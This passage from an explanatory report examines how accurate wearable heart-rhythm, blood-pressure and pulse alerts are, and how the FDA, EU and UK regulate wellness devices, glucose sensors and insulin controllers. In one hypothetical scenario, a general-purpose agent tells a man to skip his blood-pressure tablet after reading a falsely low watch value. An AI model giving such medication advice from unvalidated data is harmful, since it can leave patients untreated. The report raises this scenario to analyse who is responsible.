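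The study's patches recorded atrial fibrillation in only 34% of the 450 people. But when the watch raised an alert while someone was wearing a patch, the patch showed atrial fibrillation at that moment 84% of the time. Both figures can be right because atrial fibrillation comes and goes, so an alert in March can be correct even if a patch worn for a week in April records a normal rhythm. The 84% figure is the better measure of whether an alert is correct, and the 34% figure is how often a doctor is likely to find atrial fibrillation afterwards.

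Both figures come from the fifth of alerted people who returned a patch, and they may have been more worried or had more symptoms than the rest. *Remote Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring in the Era of Smart Wearables* gives an interval of 76% to 92% for the 84% figure, which accounts for chance but not for any bias from who returned a patch.

A Chinese study of more than 187,000 Huawei watch users had the same problem to a lesser degree. *Wearable health monitoring* reports that 424 people received an alert, 262 saw a health provider and 227 of those, or 87%, had atrial fibrillation. The share among all 424 could be anywhere from 54%, if none of the other 162 had it, to 92%, if all of them did.

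A small primary care study is more useful for estimating how many cases an alert misses, because everyone in it had an ECG at the start. *Evidence Gaps and Lessons in the Early Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* tested a phone app that reads the pulse when the user starts a measurement. The app flagged 21 of 149 people, and doctors diagnosed new atrial fibrillation in 12 of them, or 57%. Two others declined the longer recording that could have confirmed or ruled out the condition. The app missed one person with atrial flutter, a related rhythm.

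If flutter counts as a case and the unconfirmed alerts count as false, these results give a sensitivity of 12 ÷ 13, or 92%, and a specificity of 127 ÷ 136, or 93%. Both figures are rough because the app and the ECG could both have missed a brief episode. Data from the Apple Heart Study can't be used to calculate sensitivity because the study sent patches only to people who had received an alert.

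An FDA summary for Fitbit's rhythm alert gives a higher positive predictive value, 98.2%. Citeline's *FDA Explains Why It Approved Apple Watch's De Novo* reports that the agency authorised Apple's alert even though the application missed its primary endpoint. The measured accuracy of watch rhythm alerts depends on the product, the people tested and whether the confirming ECG ran at the same time as the alert.

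### The claim that cardiologists confirm only 34% to 65%

Hon and Carr-White write that cardiologists confirm only 34% to 65% of the atrial fibrillation diagnoses made by consumer devices. That would make the alerts much less reliable than most of the results above suggest, so the source they cite is worth checking.

They cite a 2024 scientific statement on AI in heart disease, which attributes the range to a recent study. The statement's reference for that study is a 2020 editorial by Frisch in the journal *Heart*. An editorial comments on other people's research, so these citations don't lead directly to a measurement.

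*Accuracy of a smartwatch based single-lead electrocardiogram device* (2020), in the same volume of the journal, compared automatic diagnoses from an ECG-recording watch strap with full 12-lead ECGs in hospital inpatients. Frisch may have been commenting on this study. If so, the range describes one accessory used by people in hospital and can't be used to judge the optical alerts that a healthy watch owner receives at home.

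The lower end of the range happens to match the 34% from the Apple Heart Study, but the match doesn't support it. The study's 34% is how often a later patch recorded atrial fibrillation, and it doesn't mean that a cardiologist rejected the other 66%.

Hon and Carr-White also write that more than 90% of alerts from wearables lead to nothing a doctor can act on. They cite a 2020 study of people whose Apple Watch had detected an abnormal pulse. That study supports the claim for one kind of alert on one brand of watch, but not for "AI-generated alerts from wearable devices" in general. The figure is also not a false-alarm rate, because an alert can be correct without leading to treatment.

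### Younger and older users

Atrial fibrillation is far more common in older people, so a larger share of their alerts should be true (a higher positive predictive value), even if the watch raises false alerts equally often at every age.

The published results show a smaller difference between age groups than one might expect. In the Apple Heart Study, patches recorded atrial fibrillation in 35% of the people aged 65 or over who returned one, and in 34% of everyone who did. The overall figure includes the older people, who received alerts more often, so the figure for younger people alone would be lower. It would be about 33% if older people made up half of those who returned a patch, and 30% if they made up 80%.

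The later patch result also depends on both whether the alert was true and whether the rhythm came back within a week. A group with fewer true alerts but more frequent episodes could get the same result as a group with more true alerts but less frequent episodes. To find out how much an alert should worry a 30-year-old, researchers would need ECGs recorded at the time of the alert from enough people that age, and few 30-year-olds get alerts.

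An agent could adjust its message to the wearer's age. For a 75-year-old, it could recommend an ECG soon. For a 30-year-old without symptoms, it could first ask for an ECG recorded on the watch, if the watch has that function, and pass the result to a doctor if the irregular rhythm appears again.

### Alerts about high blood pressure

Google's watches also offer a monthly report that may warn of high blood pressure. Boxall (2026) describes it in *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026, but I don't trust* and quotes small print saying that the feature is for wellness and information only. The feature looks for a pattern instead of measuring blood pressure as a cuff does, so the wearer then needs a cuff to find out whether the pattern means anything.

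High blood pressure is so common that many alerts will be right even if the detector is mediocre. The greater risk is that wearers who get no alert will assume their blood pressure is normal. Suppose 600 of 1,000 older wearers have high blood pressure, and over a month a detector alerts 40% of them and 8% of the others. It alerts 240 people with the condition and misses 360, who make up 49% of the 728 wearers who get no alert. A month without an alert therefore lowers the probability of high blood pressure only from 60% to 49%, yet a wearer could easily feel reassured and put off buying a cuff.

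These numbers are again invented, and real ones would differ between products. The calculation shows why a maker should publish the sensitivity of such an alert as well as the share of alerts that are true. An agent could also avoid some of the harm by never presenting the absence of an alert as good news.

### Diagnoses and rescues

Some people have clearly benefited from wearable data. *Wearable technology to inform the prediction and diagnosis of cardiorespiratory events* lists the case of a 68-year-old man who had fainted. An ECG at the clinic didn't find the cause, but his Apple Watch data showed a severe heart block, and doctors urgently implanted a pacemaker. In another case, a woman's Fitbit showed her heart rate gradually falling over two months, which led to an ECG and a diagnosis.

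*Utility of smart watches for identifying arrhythmias in children* describes 41 young patients who had used an Apple Watch to record an abnormal heart rhythm. In 29 of them, the recording led doctors to investigate and make a new diagnosis. Ten of the patients had worn a conventional portable monitor that found no abnormal rhythm. A child can wear a watch for years but a patch for only days or weeks, so the watch has more chance of recording an episode.

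These reports show that a watch can reveal a problem a clinic missed, but not how often this happens, because they describe patients who had a problem and leave out children whose watches raised a false alarm. In most of them, a doctor also interpreted the data, so they are weaker evidence for an agent that acts alone.

The benefit of loss-of-pulse detection is still an estimate. The UniSR article discusses the feature's performance since launch but gives no count of the people it has saved. Even Google would find them hard to count, because it would have to learn from ambulance services whether each wearer had really lost their pulse and whether they survived.

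### Worry, needless visits and ignored alarms

Needless medical visits are the harm with the strongest evidence. An FDA letter about Apple's rhythm alert lists unnecessary medical procedures after a false positive as a risk, and the Apple Watch study behind the 90% figure suggests that many visits end without a diagnosis that changes care. Boxall made an appointment because of his wearable data, and nobody found anything wrong. The doctors, nurses and paramedics he met all dismissed the data as unreliable and ran their own tests.

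A visit that finds nothing can still be worthwhile, and Boxall thinks it was good that the data prompted him to get checked. But such visits would be a real burden if millions of people made them. Finding out how many extra visits the alerts cause would require comparing similar people with and without alerts.

The evidence on anxiety is thinner. Hon and Carr-White say that false alarms contribute to it and cite a paper on smartwatches and health anxiety in people with atrial fibrillation, but they don't say how many users it affects or how badly. Boxall wonders whether years of tracking have made him too alert to small changes. He also cites a British poll of 2,000 adults in which 60% had looked at their data without understanding them. More than 60% had searched online for answers, and 28% had consulted a professional. These figures show confusion rather than anxiety, but a person who doesn't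 understand an alert has little means of judging whether to worry.

Frequent false alarms also teach people to ignore later ones. If wearers clear 98% of prompts and one call occurs every 75 years, the Pixel Watch shows at least one unneeded prompt for every 18 months of wear. That is probably too rare to form a habit, and an awake wearer can end the first stage by moving an arm. People would be much more likely to unplug the hypothetical home sensor because of its weekly alarm. In Fitbit's usability test, 19 people responded to simulated alarms. The test shows that they understood the screens, but not what they would do after a third false alarm at night.

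### When no alarm comes

Wearers can come to harm if they take a lack of alerts from their watch as a sign of health. According to the FDA summary, the absence of a loss-of-pulse alert does not mean that no event has occurred. The loss-of-pulse feature analyses data only when the wearer is still, and an emergency call also needs a charged device and a mobile connection.

The people most likely to have a cardiac arrest shouldn't rely on the watch to detect it. Google's feature is not for anyone with known coronary artery disease, heart muscle disease or unexplained fainting, and Google hasn't tested it in people with poor blood flow to the wrist. The validation studies included only four people in the two darkest skin tone categories, so they give little evidence about the feature's sensitivity in that group. Someone who has been prescribed a heart monitor could be harmed if they leave it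 off because the watch seems to do the same job.

False reassurance is also the hardest of these harms to count. Dispatchers record false calls and clinics record needless visits, but the watch's data doesn't show when someone ignores palpitations because the watch gave no alert. Researchers could measure part of the problem by sending ECG patches to a random sample of wearers who had never received an alert, and asking them beforehand whether they thought their heart rhythm was normal and why.

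## Who answers for accuracy when no clinician checks

A doctor who acts on a doubtful reading takes some responsibility for trusting it. An agent has no medical licence to lose, so responsibility falls on the companies behind the sensor and the software, and on users. The evidence of accuracy a company must provide depends largely on what it claims the product is for.

### Wellness products and medical devices

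US law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA judges this intent from the maker's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. Two watches with the same light sensor and algorithm can therefore face different rules.

The maker of a medium-risk device usually has to show the FDA, in an application called a 510(k), that the device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. The maker must also follow quality-control rules and report serious injuries. The FDA cleared Hilo, a cuffless blood-pressure monitor, this way in July 2025 for sale without a prescription, according to Orrick's *Will FDA's Warning Letter to WHOOP Put a Chill on Wearables?* (2025). *From Measurement to Meaning*, by the industry consultant Karow, puts the average wait for a decision at 155 to 341 days, depending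 on the route.

Makers of general wellness products can skip these steps. In 2016, Congress excluded software from the definition of a device if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. A watch is hardware, so the exclusion doesn't cover it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, the FDA uses enforcement discretion for such products, meaning it chooses not to apply its device rules. The agency could therefore tighten its policy on watches without a new law, but it would need one to regulate the excluded software.

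### What the January 2026 guidance allows

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, replaced a version from 2019. The main change concerns products that use light or another non-invasive method to estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood glucose or heart-rate variability. The FDA may now treat them as wellness products if they meet six conditions:

1. The product does not pierce the skin and is not an implant.
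2. Its technology poses no safety risk that would call for specific controls, as a laser might.
3. Its maker does not intend it for diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease.
4. Its maker does not intend it to replace a device that the FDA has authorised.
5. Its claims, functions and outputs do not guide specific clinical action.
6. The maker has validated any values that resemble those used in medical care.

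A product that qualifies can show values, ranges and trends. It can also suggest that seeing a health professional may help, but it can't name a disease, call the reading abnormal, give a clinical threshold or recommend treatment. A watch could therefore show a blood pressure of 165/100 and suggest a check-up, but not explain that the user may have hypertension, so a user who wants that explanation may well ask a chatbot.

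In one of the guidance's examples, a wristband that estimates blood pressure by PPG qualifies if the maker has validated the values. A glucose sensor with tiny needles doesn't qualify, even if the maker tells people with diabetes not to use it, because the needles pierce the skin. Continuous glucose monitors, electrocardiogram devices and anything intended for setting medication doses also remain medical devices.

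Only the sixth condition directly concerns accuracy. The guidance gives "manufacturer testing" and peer-reviewed literature as examples of validation but sets no minimum number of participants or maximum error. Suppose a watch always shows 120 mmHg, and a company tests it on healthy adults whose systolic pressure averages 120 with a standard deviation of 8. Its errors would average 0 with a standard deviation of 8, which is within the numerical limits for home cuffs, but it would read 45 mmHg too low for someone whose systolic pressure is 165.

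The cuff standard prevents this trick by requiring a range of pressures, with at least a fifth of the systolic reference readings at 140 or above. The wellness guidance doesn't require companies to follow that standard. The FDA states in the guidance that a product's inclusion under the policy does not establish that it is safe or effective.

### The case for faster access

Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time, argued that the old policy was inconsistent. The Daily Upside's *Wearable Devices Dominate CES as FDA Loosens Rules* quotes him as saying that the agency had allowed pulse rate and oxygen saturation in some wellness products but not other measurements. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026), he wanted "clear lanes" for consumer and medical products so that developers would have to guess less. RAPS's *FDA relaxes oversight of general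 wellness devices* reports that the agency issued the guidance without public input but expected it to give companies more flexibility and predictability.

Faster access could also help users. In TechTarget's *Looser FDA rules for wearables may add to provider burdens*, cardiologist Brett Atwater points out that a wearable that correctly detects hypertension could lead to early treatment. Even a rough estimate might prompt someone who has never owned a blood pressure cuff to buy one.

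There is also a legal argument for restraint. Craven (2026), in *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices*, reports that Gregory Curfman, executive editor of the medical journal *JAMA*, thinks the FDA has to respect the exclusion Congress wrote for low-risk software. Curfman would reserve strict regulation for cases where the public clearly needs protection, though he expects products that use AI may need more of it.

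When asked about accuracy, Makary said, "Let's let the market decide," and suggested that doctors choose which wearables to recommend. But buyers can't measure a watch's error without a reference device, and a watch that gives flattering readings may sell better than an accurate one. Published test results would help buyers choose accurate watches, but the guidance doesn't require companies to publish any. Doctors would need those results too, and many users never ask a doctor which watch to buy.

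An FDA spokesperson told TechTarget that the agency "can and will act" if a wellness product gives inaccurate readings, makes misleading claims or could harm patients. Its options include safety warnings, recalls and enforcement action. The agency plans to find problems through adverse event reports, consumer complaints, market surveillance and real-world data.

One weakness of that plan is that, under the guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rule that makes device manufacturers report injuries and malfunctions. Users and doctors can still send reports, but someone whose watch wrongly shows normal blood pressure has no reason to complain. If that person has a stroke two years later, neither they nor their doctor may connect it with the watch.

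### The critique by Dunn and colleagues

Jessilyn Dunn, a biomedical engineer at Duke University, and her colleagues published a critique in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* on 23 June 2026, which Martinez (2026) summarises for the university in *When Does a Fitness Tracker Become a Medical Device?* Dunn and her colleagues mainly object that a company can call its outputs "validated" when the policy sets no minimum for study design, sample size, diversity of participants, independent testing or publication. Dunn says responsibility for checking accuracy is passing from manufacturers to consumers and clinicians.

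She says that under the old arrangement, makers had to demonstrate validity to the FDA for clinically relevant measurements. That is too broad, because according to Makary, some wellness products could already report pulse rate and oxygen saturation. Her argument fits blood pressure much better, as the FDA's dealings with the wearable company WHOOP show.

The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), sent to WHOOP that July, called the company's daily blood-pressure estimate an unauthorised medical device. It said that estimating blood pressure is "not a low-risk function", even for wellness purposes. A falsely low reading could reassure someone with hypertension. If a doctor then correctly measured a high pressure, the wearable reading might lead the doctor to blame nervousness in the clinic and leave the patient untreated.

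Eleven months later, the FDA wrote in its *Closeout Letter* (2026) that it would not enforce device requirements against a modified version of the feature. MedTech Dive describes only one modification, a change to the dial's boundaries so that users wouldn't mistake its zones for clinical categories. This may reduce misinterpretation, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. The January guidance had changed the policy without addressing the earlier argument about false reassurance.

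Dunn and colleagues want minimum validation standards, more openness about performance, and a clear notice when the FDA hasn't evaluated a measurement. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, makes a similar proposal in *JAMA*. Henry reports in *It’s time to rethink how wellness apps, devices are regulated* that Whyte would leave simple products that encourage healthy habits largely alone and ask for more evidence when a product gives individual health insights or influences whether people seek care. This approach has an advantage for agents because it depends on what the software does as well as what its maker claims.

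### Stricter rules for sensors and controllers that drive insulin pumps

Glucose sensors face much more specific requirements when their readings can be used to set an insulin dose. The rule, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, requires a clinical study that represents all intended users and covers the sensor's whole measuring range and the full time a person wears it.

The rule also guards against lucky results in small studies. For readings below 70 mg/dL, the lower confidence bound on the share of accurate readings must meet the 85% minimum. A sensor with 27 accurate readings out of 30 would fail, because the lower bound is only about 76% even though the share is 90%. The Dexcom G6 passed narrowly, with 88.5% and a lower bound of 85.4%, according to Innolitics. The rule also bars a sensor if it ever read above 180 mg/dL in the study when the blood value was below 70, an error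 that could make a pump give insulin to someone whose glucose is already low.

The FDA has a separate category for glucose sensors that people can use for their own treatment decisions but that aren't intended to drive a pump. Software that uses the readings also faces stricter rules as it gets closer to a dose:

- Programs that organise past glucose data need no FDA review before sale, provided they don't calculate doses or recommend treatment, as the eCFR's *Continuous glucose monitor data management system* sets out.
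- Apps that repeat a sensor's alarm on another device must protect the data from tampering and carry a warning against using the app for dosing, under *21 C.F.R. § 862.1350*.
- Software that recommends insulin changes from sensor data is a medium-risk device with its own special requirements, listed in Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358*.
- Controllers that set the pump's dose need a 510(k), according to the FDA.

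The FDA created the controller category in December 2019. Its rule requires the controller's maker to specify which sensors can supply data and how accurate they must be, and to have a way to ensure that connected devices meet those specifications. The maker must also show that treatment stays safe when communication between devices fails, and must agree with the other manufacturers on who handles complaints and investigates injuries.

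These rules can't prevent every failure. The Libre 3 sensors with falsely low readings came from a faulty production line, which a study before sale could not have revealed. But Abbott had to report the injuries, and the FDA could classify the recall and publish the counts. A company selling a wellness watch with a similar fault might have less to act on, because it would have no blood tests to compare with the watch's readings.

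### Europe and the UK

The European Union also relies on the maker's stated purpose. Its Medical Device Regulation excludes software for lifestyle and well-being, but generally requires an independent body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Closed-loop systems such as automated insulin delivery (AID) are in the highest risk class. Unlike the United States, the EU has no numerical accuracy rule for glucose sensors.

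The regulation requires the maker of a measuring device to state its limits of accuracy. If the maker intends it for use with other equipment, the whole combination must be safe. Neither duty applies to a watch that falls outside the regulation. Similarly, the UK medicines regulator's device rules usually don't cover wellness apps that only monitor general fitness or well-being.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and bars companies from excluding liability to an injured person by contract. A court can still consider warnings when deciding whether the product was defective.

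### An unreviewed sensor and a general-purpose agent

Suppose a man who takes blood-pressure tablets wears a watch sold as a wellness product. The watch records 108/70 in his phone's health record, but his true pressure is 135/85. He asks a general-purpose agent whether to skip tonight's tablet, and the agent advises him to skip it.

The watch's maker had to validate the blood-pressure values only for wellness use, and it could choose the method. If it had advertised the watch for medication decisions, the watch would have been a medical device. But the man connected the agent through his phone, so the maker may not know the agent exists.

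The agent's developer may not have had to test this use either. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) quotes Makary as saying that the FDA would not shut down a service "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google" over one inaccurate result, though it would guard against major safety concerns. An exemption for clinical decision support offers the developer little protection. As Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* discusses, it concerns software for clinicians, who can review the basis for a recommendation, and the man can't easily do that.

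A developer that marketed its agent for adjusting blood-pressure medicine would be making a medical device and would have to show that it worked. A developer of a general-purpose agent can say that it never intended this use. That defence is weaker if the agent acts, for example by changing the schedule on an automatic pill dispenser, because an agent designed to do that does more than provide information.

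The table compares this chain with an AID system under the US rules:

| What needs testing | Wellness watch and general-purpose agent | Glucose sensor and insulin controller |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor | Maker validates clinical-looking values by its own method, without FDA review | Maker meets fixed accuracy limits in a clinical study, which the FDA reviews |
| The agent | No FDA test if it only provides general information | Maker shows the FDA that dosing is safe and effective |
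| The two together | No specific duty on either company | Controller's maker specifies suitable sensors and ensures that they comply |
| Accuracy information | No duty to send an error range or quality flag with a reading | Sensor accuracy is part of the controller's specifications |

Testing the sensor and the agent separately can miss errors that appear only when they work together. Suppose the agent advises skipping a blood pressure tablet whenever systolic pressure is below 110 mmHg, and developers have confirmed that it always follows this rule. For a user whose true pressure is 125, a sensor with no bias and a standard deviation of 8 mmHg would read below 110 about 3% of the time. With one reading a day, that would cause about one wrong recommendation a month. A standard deviation of 12 mmHg would cause about three, but the agent's own test result would be the same.

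An error range would show the agent that a systolic reading of 108 could easily mean a true pressure of 125. In a footnote to its letter to WHOOP, the FDA wrote that authorised blood-pressure devices commonly give a range with the reading, either in their labelling or on the device. But an agent that receives only "108/70" from a database doesn't get a range that is printed in the labelling. The wellness guidance allows companies to display ranges but doesn't require it, and it has no requirement for data sent to other software.

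Following the controller rule, a developer whose agent gives treatment advice could list the sensors it accepts, test the agent with real errors from each, and block treatment advice based on any other sensor. The developer is the best candidate for this duty because it chooses which data the agent uses and what the agent does with them. The sensor's maker would still have to supply the error range and quality flag, since the developer often can't see the raw signal.

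Other laws apply even when the FDA does not act. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Eases Wellness Device Regulation, But Marketing Is Still Key* warns companies that claims about wearables can cause problems under state law or with the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising. These laws mostly help after a misleading claim or an injury. An injured user may also need to show whether the sensor or the agent was at fault, which would be difficult if neither the sensor company nor the agent company kept the original reading, the software versions and the advice.

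### What TEMPO and ACCESS require

Two linked US programmes take another approach. ACCESS is a ten-year test by Medicare's innovation centre. Cooley's *Will TEMPO Accelerate Your Market ACCESS and Reimbursement?* (2025) explains that it pays care organisations for patients who reach defined health goals instead of for each service. McDermott's *FDA launches TEMPO pilot* gives a launch date of 5 July 2026 and adds that Medicare will publish outcomes adjusted for how sick the patients were.

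TEMPO lets selected manufacturers supply devices for this care before the FDA has authorised the devices for that use. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* limits the pilot to devices that don't pose a potential serious risk and that patients use alongside outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician. Covered conditions include hypertension, diabetes, chronic muscle or joint pain, and depression. The FDA plans to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

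A company can apply without submitting any accuracy data. If the FDA is interested, it asks for evidence that the device is adequately safe, works as designed and could reasonably benefit patients. It also asks for performance goals, a plan to reduce risks, and regular reports on adverse events, for example every six months. The agency expects companies to use the data they collect to apply for normal authorisation later. Until then, it may agree not to enforce some requirements, possibly including those on informed consent and ethics review.

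In July 2026, the FDA (2026) chose Dexcom as the first participant in the pilot. The company's Glucose Health Program offers tailored guidance and "AI insights" to patients and their health professionals or caregivers, and is intended to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes. The program combines a sensor with software that interprets the readings, so the pilot could produce useful evidence on how the two work together.

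The FDA does not include error ranges or quality flags in the information it requests for TEMPO. It could ask a particular company for them, but a company could report better average outcomes without showing how its software handles a bad reading. Paying care organisations for results gives them a reason to avoid harmful advice, provided the results come from an independent measurement. If a sensor that read 10 mmHg too low both guided treatment and measured success, a patient with a pressure of 145 would appear to have reached 135. Because both programmes involve clinician supervision, neither will show how safely an agent works alone.

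### Whether disclaimers work

A disclaimer can help a company show that it doesn't intend a product for medical use, but the evidence on whether it changes what users do is mostly indirect. In its letter to WHOOP, the FDA cited people who used the blood-pressure feature to monitor their hypertension despite the disclaimers, without saying how many.

Whyte compares wellness technology with dietary supplements, which US companies can sell with claims about memory or prostate health if they add a disclaimer. Henry cites studies suggesting that consumers may still infer more validation than exists. The comparison is plausible, but people might trust a watch that shows them a new personal number every day more than a bottle of pills, or less if the number keeps conflicting with how they feel.

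A British poll that Boxall cites suggests that many people don't understand their wearable data. A disclaimer against relying on a reading doesn't tell these users how wrong the reading could be or what to do instead.

Atwater says that patients tend to keep believing the first result they see, even after better equipment contradicts it. Dunn adds that people often confirm an abnormal wearable reading with an authorised device but may accept a normal one without checking, though she calls the evidence anecdotal. If both are right, a disclaimer is least likely to help with falsely normal readings. A message such as "This estimate can miss high blood pressure. Check it with a cuff this week" would at least give the user a specific step.

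Researchers could test this in a randomised trial by showing people with hypertension the same falsely normal reading with no warning, a standard disclaimer, an error range or a request to use a cuff. They could then count how many people measured again and how many would have skipped a tablet, before telling everyone the reading was false.

Even a disclaimer that people always followed could fail with an agent. The watch's app may show the warning beside the blood pressure reading, while the health record passes only the number to the agent. To limit what the agent does, the warning would have to be sent with the reading in a form software can act on, such as a field that marks the value as unsuitable for medication decisions.
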